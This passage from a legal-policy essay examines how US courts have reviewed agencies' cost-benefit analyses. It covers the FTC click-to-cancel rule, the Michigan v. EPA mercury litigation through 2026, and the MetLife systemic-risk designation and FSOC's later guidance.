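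The Eleventh Circuit vacated the funding plan but delayed the effect of its judgment for sixty days, calling the choice of remedy close. The outdated analysis alone might not have justified vacatur, because a new one might have led to the same plan. The more serious flaw was that the exchanges could pass all of their costs on to brokers, though the SEC had always said that both groups would pay. The SEC later issued another order in the matter, and the petitioners returned to the same court. In late May 2026, SIFMA, a large securities trade association, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton (2026) also took their side in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*.

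### An analysis that came too late

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its "click to cancel" rule without a ruling on the quality of its figures. The rule required sellers to make a subscription at least as easy to cancel as it was to start. Section 22 of the FTC Act requires the agency to publish a preliminary analysis of a proposed rule and its alternatives, and later a final analysis. An amendment is exempt if the FTC estimates that its annual effect on the economy will be below $100 million. The FTC was amending a 1973 rule and estimated that the effect would be below that threshold, so it published no preliminary analysis.

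An administrative law judge then held hearings on the costs. The FTC estimated that 106,000 businesses offered such subscriptions. Even at the lowest professional rates, costs would exceed $100 million unless each business needed fewer than twenty-three hours of help. The judge found so few hours clearly unrealistic. The FTC accepted the finding but went straight to the final rule and published only the final analysis.

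On 8 July 2025, in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Eighth Circuit vacated an entire FTC rule six days before businesses had to comply. The agency had not prepared a preliminary analysis. Section 22 of the FTC Act forbids courts to review the contents or adequacy of an FTC analysis, but lets them set aside a rule if the agency "failed entirely" to prepare one. An inadequate preliminary analysis would therefore not have been grounds for vacating the rule.

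The FTC argued that the omission was harmless because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The Eighth Circuit replied that businesses had lost the chance to comment on the costs and benefits of milder alternatives while the FTC might still have changed its mind. The court also feared that an agency could avoid scrutiny by starting with an unrealistically low estimate. That concern is reasonable, though the court found no bad faith. An agency whose first cost estimate proves badly wrong should therefore publish a new proposal, even if that takes another year.

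### Differences of statute and differences between courts

| Rule and court | Statutory duty | Missing item | Agency's excuse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckers' hours, D.C. Circuit, 2004 | Protect drivers' health | Effect on health | Covered by its study of safety | Vacated |
| Fuel economy, Ninth Circuit, 2008 | "Maximum feasible" standard | Value of cutting carbon | Estimates varied too much | Sent back for new standards |
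| Fund registration, D.C. Circuit, 2013 | "Consider" costs and benefits | Value of data in preventing crises | Not measurable | None; rule upheld |
| Conflict minerals, D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Congress ordered the rule; "consider" efficiency and competition | Humanitarian benefit | No data | None on cost |
| Buybacks, Fifth Circuit, 2023 | "Consider" efficiency and competition | Response to data; proof of the problem | Effects not quantifiable | 30 days to repair, then vacated |
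| Lending and short sales, Fifth Circuit, 2025 | The same | Combined impact | Other rule only proposed | Remand without vacatur |
| Audit trail, Eleventh Circuit, 2025 | APA only | Updated analysis | 2016 analysis sound when made | Vacated after a delay |
| Subscriptions, Eighth Circuit, 2025 | Publish a preliminary analysis | The analysis itself | First estimate under $100 million | Vacated |

Some of these results depend on the statute. Most agencies have no equivalent of section 22, and few must protect drivers' health. But statutory wording cannot explain why the CFTC won in 2013 and the SEC lost in 2023, since Congress told both agencies to "consider" economic effects. The facts explain much of the difference. The fund companies could not say how to calculate the value of preventing a crisis, whereas the business groups in the buyback case named databases the SEC could use.

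The courts still differ over how much proof an agency needs that a problem exists. The D.C. Circuit accepted a purely precautionary rule in its 2005 mutual-fund decision. Smith's insistence on a genuine problem leaves much less room for precaution, so an agency defending a rule against a disaster that has never happened would much prefer to be in the D.C. Circuit.

The agency may not get to choose which circuit reviews its rule, because challengers can often file where they or their members are based. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, brought the buyback case in the Fifth Circuit together with a Texas business association and the chamber of commerce of Longview, Texas. When opponents file in several circuits, as they did against the FTC, a judicial panel picks one at random, so the same rule might survive or fail depending on which circuit is picked.

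### What judges should require

Scholars disagree about whether judges should demand more numbers. Cecot and Viscusi, who found that judges approved most of the analyses in their sample in full, are fairly optimistic about judicial review. They think judges can recognise unsupported assumptions and missing alternatives, and that the prospect of review encourages agencies to do better work. Their sample cannot show whether the prospect of review has this effect, because it leaves out rules that agencies abandoned or delayed for fear of a lawsuit.

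The law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, takes a middle position in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017). He argues that, unless a statute forbids the comparison, an agency that does not try to weigh costs against benefits will struggle to show that it acted rationally. But it can have good reasons for not giving a full set of figures, such as missing data or a concern for fairness that dollar totals do not capture. In his view, judges should ask for those reasons and then mostly defer. The CFTC decision fits this approach well, and a court applying it would also have faulted the SEC for its silence about the buyback data.

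Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, argue in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018) that courts should go further and require cost-benefit analysis wherever the statute permits it, and that judges are competent to review it. They were writing after *Michigan v. EPA* had encouraged such arguments. In an earlier article on unquantified benefits, they criticised agencies for giving up on numbers too easily. They argued that an agency adopting a rule costing $500 million has implicitly judged the benefits to be worth at least that much, so it may as well state its best guess and let others test it.

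This is a sound way to think, but whether it is good legal advice depends on how judges treat guesses. An agency that estimates the yearly chance of an unprecedented disaster at 1 in 10,000 must explain why it did not choose 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The court in *Business Roundtable* dismissed a much more modest prediction, about how company boards would behave, as speculation. Unless judges accept a wide range that is honestly explained, agencies will have good reason to describe such a danger in words and call it immeasurable.

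## Michigan v. EPA and the duty to consider cost, 2015 to 2026

Most of the agencies in the previous cases had tried to analyse costs and benefits, and their opponents attacked gaps in their analyses. When EPA decided to regulate mercury from power plants, it instead declared cost irrelevant to the decision, although the Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate only if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court rejected that position in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Judges still disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond that phrase.

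### The mercury finding and its price

Coal contains traces of mercury, and when power plants burn it, some of the mercury escapes, settles in lakes and rivers, and builds up in fish. If a woman eats enough contaminated fish during pregnancy, the mercury can harm her child's brain. In 1990 Congress told EPA to control mercury and many other hazardous air pollutants across industry, but it treated power plants separately because other programmes, such as the new one on acid rain, might reduce their emissions anyway. EPA had to study what hazards would remain, and then regulate the plants if it found regulation appropriate and necessary.

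EPA made that finding in 2000, tried unsuccessfully to withdraw it, and confirmed it in 2012. It reasoned that regulation was appropriate because the emissions threatened health and the environment and controls were available, and necessary because the Act's other requirements had not removed the threat.

Along with its 2012 emission limits, EPA published the cost-benefit analysis that White House orders require. It estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year and that cutting hazardous pollutants would bring benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year, making the cost 1,600 to 2,400 times as large. But the benefit figure counted only the IQ that children would otherwise lose because their mothers had eaten mercury-contaminated freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. EPA had no dollar figure for mercury's other effects or for cancers caused by other toxic metals from the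 same chimneys.

The limits would also reduce pollution that they did not directly target. The equipment that captures toxic metals and acid gases also removes soot and sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms fine particles in the air. EPA expected the cut in fine particles to prevent up to 11,000 early deaths a year. Including these side benefits raised the estimated total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, roughly four to nine times the cost. But EPA conceded that this analysis had played no part in its finding.

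### Scalia's argument

Michigan, other states, and industry groups sued. They lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit but won 5–4 in the Supreme Court.

Justice Antonin Scalia started from *State Farm*, which requires an agency to consider the relevant factors before it decides. He read the statute's word "appropriate" as a broad term that naturally includes all the relevant factors, a description he borrowed from Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in the D.C. Circuit. Cost is one of those factors, he reasoned, because it would not be rational, let alone appropriate, to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits. He concluded that EPA had read the statute unreasonably when it called cost irrelevant.

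Scalia noted that the same part of the Act ordered a study of mercury that had to cover the cost of control technology, which suggested that Congress thought cost mattered. He also defined cost to include any disadvantage of a rule, not just the expense of complying. The government had conceded that, on its reading, EPA would still call regulation appropriate even if the control equipment harmed health more than the emissions did. Scalia answered that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good".

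The majority in *Michigan* did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis that gives every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value, and it left EPA to decide, within reason, how to account for cost. An agency that cannot put a monetary value on a danger could therefore satisfy *Michigan* by comparing the danger with the expense in words. The majority did not specify how far costs may outweigh benefits before a rule stops being appropriate.

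### Could cost wait until later?

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with three others, agreed that cost is almost always relevant to regulation and that the rule would have been unreasonable if EPA had given cost no thought at all. But in her view, EPA had considered cost for more than a decade, at the stage when it could do so usefully.

Kagan's argument depended on how the Act sets emission limits. Once EPA decides to regulate an industry, it must require existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent in their category, a minimum called the floor. Kagan thought the floor already reflected cost, because the cleanest plants had reached it while staying in business. EPA could also create separate categories, so that plants burning an unusual type of coal did not face limits designed for others, and it could let a company average emissions across several units.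 It could require more than the floor only after considering cost.

She added that EPA could not have produced a meaningful cost estimate when it made the finding, because it did not yet know what the limits would be. Under the Act, EPA regulates other industries in the same order, first deciding whether to regulate and later considering cost. She also pointed out that EPA did later publish a full analysis, in which the measured benefits greatly exceeded the cost.

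Scalia's main reply was that, under *Chenery*, the Court could uphold the finding only on the grounds EPA had given. EPA had said that cost was irrelevant to the finding, not that it could consider cost later because later steps would keep the rule affordable. He also thought the comparison with other industries weakened EPA's case, because Congress had written narrower tests for them, concerned mainly with how much they pollute and how dangerous the pollution is. By EPA's logic, he wrote, someone could decide that it was appropriate to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because he planned to think about cost when choosing the sound system. Kagan compared EPA instead to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing there will be time to shop around.

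Scalia's comparison is more apt than it first seems, because the floor binds every plant whatever the expense. Later attention to cost can make the rule cheaper but cannot reverse the decision to have one. The cleanest plants have met the floor, but that does not show what an old plant would have to spend to meet it. Kagan was right, though, that a precise estimate was impossible in 2000. The majority seems to have accepted this, because it said EPA owed a preliminary estimate at that stage. An agency that declares a new technology dangerous before writing the detailed rules should therefore put at least a rough range of costs in the record for the first decision, rather than rely on a promise to consider cost later.

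### The finding from 2016 to 2026

After the ruling, the D.C. Circuit left the mercury limits in force while EPA reconsidered, and many plants had already installed the equipment. In February 2016, as SCOTUSblog's *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* records, states asked the Supreme Court to block the limits, but Chief Justice John Roberts refused.

In April 2016 EPA again found regulation appropriate and necessary, this time after considering cost. Under its preferred method, EPA compared the $9.6 billion annual cost with the size of the industry. It found that the cost equalled about 3 percent of annual electricity sales and concluded that the industry could bear it and still supply power reliably. EPA then weighed that burden against the danger to health, including effects it could not measure, without putting the benefits in dollars. As an alternative, it pointed to its earlier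 cost-benefit analysis, with the side benefits included. Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold after the presidency changed.

The first Trump administration withdrew the finding in May 2020. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020) mainly compared the cost with the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants. The estimates were again billions of dollars in cost and $4 million to $6 million in benefits. EPA acknowledged that hazardous pollution had other effects with no dollar value, but judged that they could not make up so large a difference. It refused to let the benefits of reducing fine particles do so, because a different part of the Act deals with that pollution. EPA still kept the emission limits, because the Act has a separate procedure for releasing an industry from them.

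At $10 million per statistical life, the unpriced harms would have to equal about 960 deaths a year to match the rule's cost. EPA had not counted nearly that many deaths from mercury and the other hazardous pollutants. It had counted up to 11,000 from fine particles, so the side benefits of reducing them could alone justify the rule many times over if they were allowed to be considered.

EPA reversed itself again under President Biden in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), which took effect on 6 March 2023. The agency now preferred to consider all the circumstances together. It gave weight to unpriced harms, to people who depend on fish they catch themselves, and to newer research linking mercury to fatal heart attacks. It also concluded that its original cost forecast was substantially too high. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA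 treated the gains from cutting hazardous pollutants as sufficient on their own but affirmed that it could also count the side benefits.

By then some regulated firms wanted the finding restored. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, had supported this for the sake of business certainty. It said the power sector had spent $18 billion on compliance since the rule took effect.

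| Finding | Unpriced harm from hazardous pollutants | Side benefits from fewer fine particles | Was regulation appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Weighed against the burden on the industry | Counted in an alternative analysis | Yes |
| 2020 | Judged too small to close the gap | Not allowed to close the gap | No |
| 2023 | Given substantial weight | Counted as further support | Yes |

New evidence explains part of the change in 2023, but the method of counting explains most of the difference between 2016 and 2020. No court has ruled on which method was lawful. The majority in *Michigan* expressly declined to decide whether EPA could count side benefits.

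The argument against counting these co-benefits is that Congress gave EPA a separate programme for fine particles, with its own limits and procedures. If EPA can justify almost any rule on toxic metals by the soot it also removes, it can use one programme to escape the restrictions on another. This is a reasonable concern about an agency's motives, but the avoided deaths are still real. And if Scalia's definition of cost requires EPA to count the unintended harm that control equipment does to health, it is hard to see why EPA should ignore the health benefits.

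The treatment of harms without a dollar value would matter more for an unprecedented disaster. Under the 2020 method, an agency starts with the benefits that have a dollar value and then considers whether the others could make up the difference. If it had no dollar estimate for the harm it feared, it would start close to zero and have to justify almost the whole cost of its rule with unpriced benefits. Under the 2016 and 2023 methods, it could present the possible catastrophe and the cost side by side. *Michigan* seems to permit either approach, so an agency should explain which it is using and why, and should expect the next administration to prefer the other.

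In 2024 EPA tightened the limits after evaluating the cost and feasibility of the available technology, an approach it called consistent with *Michigan* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). The second Trump administration repealed those changes in February 2026. The repeal removed a stricter limit on particles, which serve as a proxy for toxic metals, a requirement to monitor those particles continuously, and a tighter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Weakened Mercury Emissions Standards for Oil- and Coal- Fired Power Plants*, 2026). EPA expected the repeal to save about $670 million through 2037.

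The repeal returned the industry to the 2012 limits. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) restricts the repeal to specific amendments from 2024, so the 2023 finding that regulation is appropriate and necessary still stands. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court, in a filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation.

### How far the duty reaches

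Read broadly, *Michigan* requires every agency to consider cost unless its statute forbids it. Scalia wrote that reasonable regulation ordinarily requires attention to both the advantages and the disadvantages of a decision, and nothing in that sentence is specific to mercury. Kagan's dissent also supports this reading. She thought an agency that ignores economic considerations acts unreasonably unless Congress provides otherwise, so all nine justices accepted that cost ordinarily matters.

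Read narrowly, the case interprets only one provision. Scalia acknowledged that even the phrase "appropriate and necessary" would not include cost in some settings, and he relied on the nearby request for a mercury study. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) observed on the day of the decision that both sides had applied the ordinary *Chevron* test and disagreed only about the result. *Loper Bright*, which ended that test, cited *Michigan* for the point that a word like "appropriate" leaves agencies some flexibility. Judges may therefore still find that Congress let the agency choose how to weigh cost.

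The D.C. Circuit has read *Michigan* narrowly in two cases about national air-quality standards, which *Whitman* requires EPA to set without regard to cost. The Act requires EPA to revise those standards "as may be appropriate". In one of the cases, *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019), challengers argued that after *Michigan* the word "appropriate" required EPA to consider cost. The court disagreed because the same sentence ties "appropriate" to the instruction to protect public health.

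In *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, published by FindLaw, the challengers to the 2024 soot standard conceded that EPA must ignore cost when it chooses the level of a standard, but argued that it must consider cost when it decides whether to revise one. EPA, under new leadership, joined them in attacking its own rule for ignoring cost. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in June 2026 because considering cost in the decision to revise would have the same forbidden effect as considering it in the choice of level. The court added that *Michigan* "reinforces rather than undermines" the earlier rule against considering cost, because Scalia had distinguished the two statutes. The petitions for Supreme Court review, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Kentucky Attorney General, both challenge the ruling on cost.

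Other judges have gone further. Kavanaugh argued in a 2016 dissent that EPA had to consider cost before it withdrew permission for a coal mine to dump waste in streams, although the relevant part of the Clean Water Act refers only to unacceptable harm to the environment. His colleagues did not decide the point, because they thought the company had not properly raised it. That year a federal trial judge also applied *Michigan* to the designation of MetLife.

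The clearest appellate decision adopting a broad reading of *Michigan* concerns charter fishing boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that reports their position at least once an hour, year-round. The device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month in fees, so an owner would pay $3,480 to $3,900 in the first year, or 13 to 15 percent of a typical net income of about $26,000. The agency wanted to verify when boats left the dock and how long they stayed out, but captains already had to report this, and the government's lawyer could not identify any inaccurate reports.

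The Fifth Circuit struck down the requirement in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), giving two reasons that depended on cost. First, the fisheries statute authorises measures that are "necessary and appropriate", and Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod held that a measure meets this description only if, at a minimum, its benefits "reasonably outweigh its costs". Citing Scalia's definition of cost, she included the loss of privacy as well as the price of the device. Second, she reasoned that costs and benefits are an important aspect of any regulatory problem, so an agency that does not rationally consider them acts arbitrarily under the APA and *State Farm*.

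Only one of the other two judges joined these parts of the opinion, but that gave them a majority, and the Fifth Circuit treats each alternative ground as binding. The second ground matters most for other agencies because it does not depend on the word "appropriate". It does not directly contradict the D.C. Circuit, since even the broad reading makes an exception where Congress has excluded cost. But if a statute does not mention cost, an agency in the Fifth Circuit should assume that it must address it, while in the D.C. Circuit the agency could still argue that the statute's context makes cost irrelevant.

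Elrod's test is also stricter than the one in *Michigan*. Scalia required EPA to consider cost and said that a rule must not do significantly more harm than good. Elrod required the benefits to outweigh the costs, though she said the agency need not perform a strict cost-benefit analysis. A rule whose costs and benefits are close, or whose benefits are very uncertain, could pass Scalia's test and fail Elrod's.

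Two passages in her opinion would still help an agency that fears a rare disaster. She accepted that an agency need not always wait for an actual violation before taking steps to detect one. She also quoted a 1984 asbestos decision in which the Fifth Circuit declined to call a rule's cost unreasonable if the rule "in fact alleviates a grave danger". But the agency would have difficulty showing that its rule does so "in fact". Although OSHA could point to decades of deaths among asbestos workers in the 1984 case, the judges set aside its emergency limit, partly because they doubted its estimate of how many lives six months of protection would save.

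## MetLife and the cost of being designated a systemic risk, 2014 to 2026

Less than a year after *Michigan*, a federal trial judge applied it to FSOC's designation of the insurer MetLife. A designation is an official finding that one named company poses a special risk, and FSOC feared that MetLife's collapse could set off a financial crisis. MetLife had not collapsed, so FSOC could not show from experience what would follow. But it knew that regulators had failed to see the danger posed by another large insurer, American International Group (AIG), in the 2008 crisis.

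### How FSOC designates a company

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two-thirds of FSOC's voting members must agree, including its chair, the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can do this if "material financial distress" at the company (roughly, near-insolvency) "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". It can also do so if the company's activities could pose such a threat because of their nature, size or links to other firms.

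FSOC must consider ten factors: the company's leverage, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its dealings with other significant financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its importance as a source of credit for low-income and underserved communities in particular, the extent to which it manages assets rather than owns them, the nature and scale of its activities, how closely other agencies already regulate it, its assets, and its liabilities, especially short-term funding. None of the ten is the cost of designation. FSOC must also consider "any other risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate".

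After FSOC designates a company, the Federal Reserve must set standards for it that cover at least capital, borrowing, liquidity, risk management, concentration of exposures, and a plan for winding the company up if it fails. When FSOC designated MetLife, the Federal Reserve had not yet written these standards for insurers, so nobody knew exactly what the designation would require.

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. Over the following year, officials met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. On 18 December 2014, FSOC voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, relying only on the first ground, distress. It concluded that firms with money at stake in MetLife could suffer large losses, that MetLife might have to sell assets quickly and disrupt markets, that existing regulators could not prevent either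 outcome, and that the company's complexity would make it hard to wind up. MetLife sued. The Act limits the court in such a suit to deciding whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

### The cost holding, step by step

MetLife argued that the designation would impose billions of dollars in costs on a company it was supposed to make safer. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had said in its decision that no law required the cost-benefit analysis MetLife wanted. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation, partly because FSOC had ignored cost.

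The judge first found that FSOC had deliberately refused to consider cost. In the sentence she quoted from its decision, FSOC rejected only a cost-benefit analysis, not all consideration of cost. But FSOC's lawyers went further in court and argued that the cost to a company could not properly count at all, so this finding looks sound.

Second, she relied on the word "appropriate" in the catch-all. The Supreme Court had held in *Michigan* that the word naturally includes cost, and she reasoned that it must do so here too. FSOC pointed out that other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require an agency to weigh costs and benefits, which suggests that Congress deliberately left the requirement out of section 113. Collyer replied that the Court had rejected the same inference in *Michigan*.

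This step is weaker than it looks, because "appropriate" applies to different things in the two statutes. In the Clean Air Act it describes the decision to regulate, to which cost is plainly relevant. In section 113 it describes the additional risk-related factors that FSOC may take into account, and a duty to consider whatever other risk factors FSOC deems appropriate is not a duty to consider cost. FSOC's discretion still has limits, since under *State Farm* it could not leave out an obviously important risk by declining to deem it appropriate. But that limit would require FSOC to consider cost only if cost is itself a risk.

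Collyer's third step was essential because the catch-all covers only "risk-related" factors. FSOC argued that the expense to a company has nothing to do with whether its distress could threaten the financial system. Collyer answered with FSOC's own 2012 guidance, under which some of the statutory factors help to assess how vulnerable a company is to distress. If "risk" includes the risk that MetLife gets into trouble, a burden of billions of dollars could be risk-related because it could weaken MetLife. She noted that FSOC had never responded to this argument.

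Suppose an insurer has a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing in any year, and a collapse would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. The stricter capital rules that come with designation would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, but the expense of complying would weaken the company and add back a chance of 1 in 5,000. The expected harm would then be $1.2 billion a year, so designation would still make the public safer, though by less than FSOC might have assumed. If the expense added back 1 in 500 instead, the expected harm would rise to $3 billion a year, and designation would make the public less safe.

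A cost of this kind is plainly relevant to risk, and FSOC should have answered the point if MetLife raised it before the designation. MetLife also complained that it would have to raise prices and leave some markets, which would reduce choice and competition. More expensive life insurance hurts customers, but it has no obvious bearing on the chance of a financial crisis. Collyer moved from costs that affect risk to costs in general without explaining why. She found that costs might make MetLife more fragile, then concluded that nobody could know whether the designation did "significantly more harm than good". That phrase, from *Michigan*, covers every kind of harm, which is broader than the word "risk-related" allows.

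It is also doubtful that the narrow kind of cost would matter often. Much of the expense of designation comes from holding more capital, which means that shareholders fund more of the business and lenders less. This can reduce shareholders' returns, but the company keeps the capital and can use it to absorb losses. It does not recover what it spends on examiners, reports and compliance staff. A commenter later estimated that AIG spent $100 million to $150 million a year on compliance while it was designated. FSOC took no position on the figure, which is far below the billions that MetLife alleged.

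### Does designation itself have a cost?

In her fourth step, Collyer rejected FSOC's argument that designation was the only decision before the court and that any expense would come from standards the Federal Reserve had yet to write. She replied that the *Michigan* dissenters had made the same argument and lost. FSOC, like EPA, had called cost irrelevant instead of saying it would consider cost later, so *Chenery* barred the argument.

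She was right about *Chenery*, and the case for considering cost early is in one respect stronger here than in *Michigan*. EPA would have written the emission limits itself, whereas FSOC leaves regulation of the designated company to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve can adjust its standards to the company's size and business, but it does not decide whether the company should have been designated. FSOC must review each designation every year, but it reviews only whether the company still meets the statutory standard, so on FSOC's own reading it would not consider cost then either.

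FSOC's position was more reasonable than EPA's in another respect. EPA had a cost estimate for its rule, while FSOC would have had to estimate the cost of standards that did not exist. But FSOC knew the Act's minimum list of standards and could have asked what banks already spent on similar requirements. That would have given a rough range, or at least indicated which requirements were likely to be expensive for an insurer.

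Designation can also affect a company before any standard takes effect. Lenders may charge more because they expect lower profits, or less because they expect closer supervision. The guidance FSOC proposed in 2026 lists higher capital costs and less room to innovate among the possible costs to the company, and cheaper capital and better credit ratings among the possible benefits. Designation therefore has a cost of its own, but in 2014 the size of that cost was very uncertain, and perhaps so was whether it outweighed the benefits to the company. An agency facing such uncertainty can satisfy *Michigan* by explaining it, but FSOC lost on this point because it had declined to consider the cost of designation.

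### FSOC's reply from the statute

FSOC gave its fullest answer to the ruling seven years later, in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). Because FSOC has to decide whether distress at a company *could* threaten the financial system, it assumes that the company is in distress and works out what would follow. On this reading, a cost that makes distress more likely does not change FSOC's conclusion, since it assesses the consequences of distress, not its likelihood.

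This is a good reading of the first ground for designation, though not the only one. Several of the ten factors, such as leverage and reliance on short-term funding, affect both how likely a company is to fail and how badly its failure would hurt others. Compliance costs can also affect both. A company that has spent heavily on compliance may have less left to repay its creditors when it fails. FSOC answered that no commenter had described a credible case in which this would matter, and that capital and liquidity rules reduce the danger even when they are expensive.

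FSOC also argued that Congress had already decided that designation is justified whenever a company meets the standard, and that FSOC should not second-guess that judgment. The D.C. Circuit had accepted similar reasoning about conflict minerals, but in that case Congress had ordered the SEC to write the rule, whereas under Section 113 FSOC "may" designate a company. FSOC pointed to another section under which it "shall" require supervision of companies that may pose risks to stability. Yet in the same document it said that designation was not its default response and that it expected to deal with most risks through existing regulators. If FSOC chooses between designation and milder measures, it is natural to consider the cost of each, even if the Act does not require it to.

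Together, these arguments make Collyer's statutory holding look vulnerable. The more general principle in *State Farm*, that an agency may not ignore an important aspect of the problem, supports her result better. She cited that principle but did not rest the holding on it alone.

### Exposures, losses and probabilities

Collyer also cancelled the designation because FSOC had departed from its 2012 guidance in two ways without admitting it. Both departures concerned numbers that FSOC had declined to produce.

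The first change concerned the likelihood of distress. FSOC's guidance had sorted the statutory factors into six categories and said that three of them "seek to assess the vulnerability" of a company to distress. When MetLife asked for that assessment, FSOC replied that all six categories assessed only the effects of distress, and that it had never committed to evaluating the probability. Collyer called this a plain change of policy. FSOC's lawyers then pointed to a passage in the designation where FSOC had called the threshold MetLife wanted "unduly high and falsely precise". She found that the passage addressed the Act's requirements, not the guidance, and that it seemed to be about the probability of disruption in the markets, not of distress at MetLife.

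Collyer therefore never decided whether an agency may refuse to estimate a probability because the figure would be falsely precise. FSOC lost because it had told companies it would assess their vulnerability and then did not. An agency that has made no such commitment could still make that argument. The objection is fair against a single figure, such as a 0.13 percent chance of insolvency within a year, but weaker against a range or a ranking of companies by fragility.

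FSOC's second departure from its guidance was in how it assessed severity. The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough "to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". In the designation, FSOC mostly added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." FSOC noted, for instance, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate the losses, identify which institutions would then have to sell assets, or explain how the markets would become unstable.

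An exposure can be much larger than the resulting loss. If the holders of that $30.6 billion recovered 90 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $3.1 billion, and if they recovered 70 cents, about $9.2 billion. Whether either loss would damage the economy depends on who bears it and how much they have borrowed. MetLife had asked FSOC to apply an expected recovery rate and to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral (assets that creditors could seize if MetLife did not pay). FSOC refused, reasoning that creditors would rush to sell the collateral, pushing down prices and hurting everyone else who held similar assets.

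That reasoning is plausible, since forced sales of this kind are a well-known way for a crisis to spread. But Collyer observed that FSOC had quantified neither this harm nor the one it replaced. Her criticism was somewhat demanding for a court that is supposed to defer to experts, because the Act refers to a threat that distress "could" pose. FSOC itself, however, had chosen a definition that required significant damage to the economy, and it could have met that definition without estimating probabilities. For example, it could have described two or three ways in which MetLife might fail, with a rough range of losses for each and a list of the institutions likely to be hit. This is close to what the Ninth Circuit had expected of the NRC for an attack on stored nuclear fuel.

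### What the ruling requires and whom it binds

People who accept the ruling still disagree about how much analysis it requires. Several commenters told FSOC in 2023 that *MetLife* legally requires a cost-benefit analysis before every designation, which FSOC denied. Parts of the opinion support the commenters' reading. Collyer called cost-benefit analysis a central part of the administrative process and wrote that cost "must be balanced against benefit". She also suggested that three D.C. Circuit decisions, including the one that had excused the CFTC from quantifying what could not be measured, might not still be good law after *Michigan*.

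The narrower reading of Collyer's ruling is more convincing. She held that FSOC acted unlawfully by refusing to consider cost at all. She drew the duty to consider it from *Michigan*, which did not require a formal analysis, and a trial judge could hardly derive a stricter duty from that decision than the Supreme Court had found in it. FSOC could probably have complied by writing a few pages on the likely burdens of designation and why the danger justified them.

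The ruling also carries little formal weight. FSOC appealed, but the parties settled in 2018, ending the appeal without a decision. In the settlement, FSOC maintained that the designation had been lawful, and MetLife gave up the right to argue that the cost holding bound FSOC in later proceedings. The district court declined to vacate the holding, but said its opinion was "not binding on others" and had at most persuasive value. The D.C. Circuit has since read *Michigan* narrowly in *Murray Energy*, and FSOC cited that decision in 2023 as a reason not to follow *MetLife*.

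The next company to challenge its designation might do better outside Washington. It can sue either there or in the federal district where it has its home office, so a company based in Texas could choose a court bound by the Fifth Circuit's broader reading of *Michigan* in the charter-boat case. FSOC could reply that Congress excluded cost by listing only factors related to risk, but it would have to win that argument without *Chevron*, which it relied on in the MetLife case.

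### The guidance from 2012 to 2026

FSOC has changed its position more often than the courts have. It designated four companies, including MetLife, in 2013 and 2014, and rewrote its guidance in 2019 and 2023. In 2026 it proposed to return to most of the 2019 version.

| Guidance | Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Likelihood of distress | Damage that counts as a "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
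| 2012 | Not promised | "Vulnerability" to distress, which Collyer read as likelihood | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Promised, in numbers where possible | Assessed | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | Dropped | Dropped | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity |
| 2026 (proposed) | Promised again | Assessed again | "Severe damage" to the economy |

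Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would designate a company only after existing regulators had failed to deal with the danger, and only if the expected benefits to financial stability justified the expected costs. It would explain any cost or benefit that it could not quantify. Commenters asked FSOC to assess how likely a risk was before raising it with other regulators, but it declined because a separate assessment might restrict its work unnecessarily.

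FSOC made no designations under that guidance, so there is no example of the analysis it promised. Two former chairs of FSOC and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve estimated that designating a company under the guidance would take at least six years.

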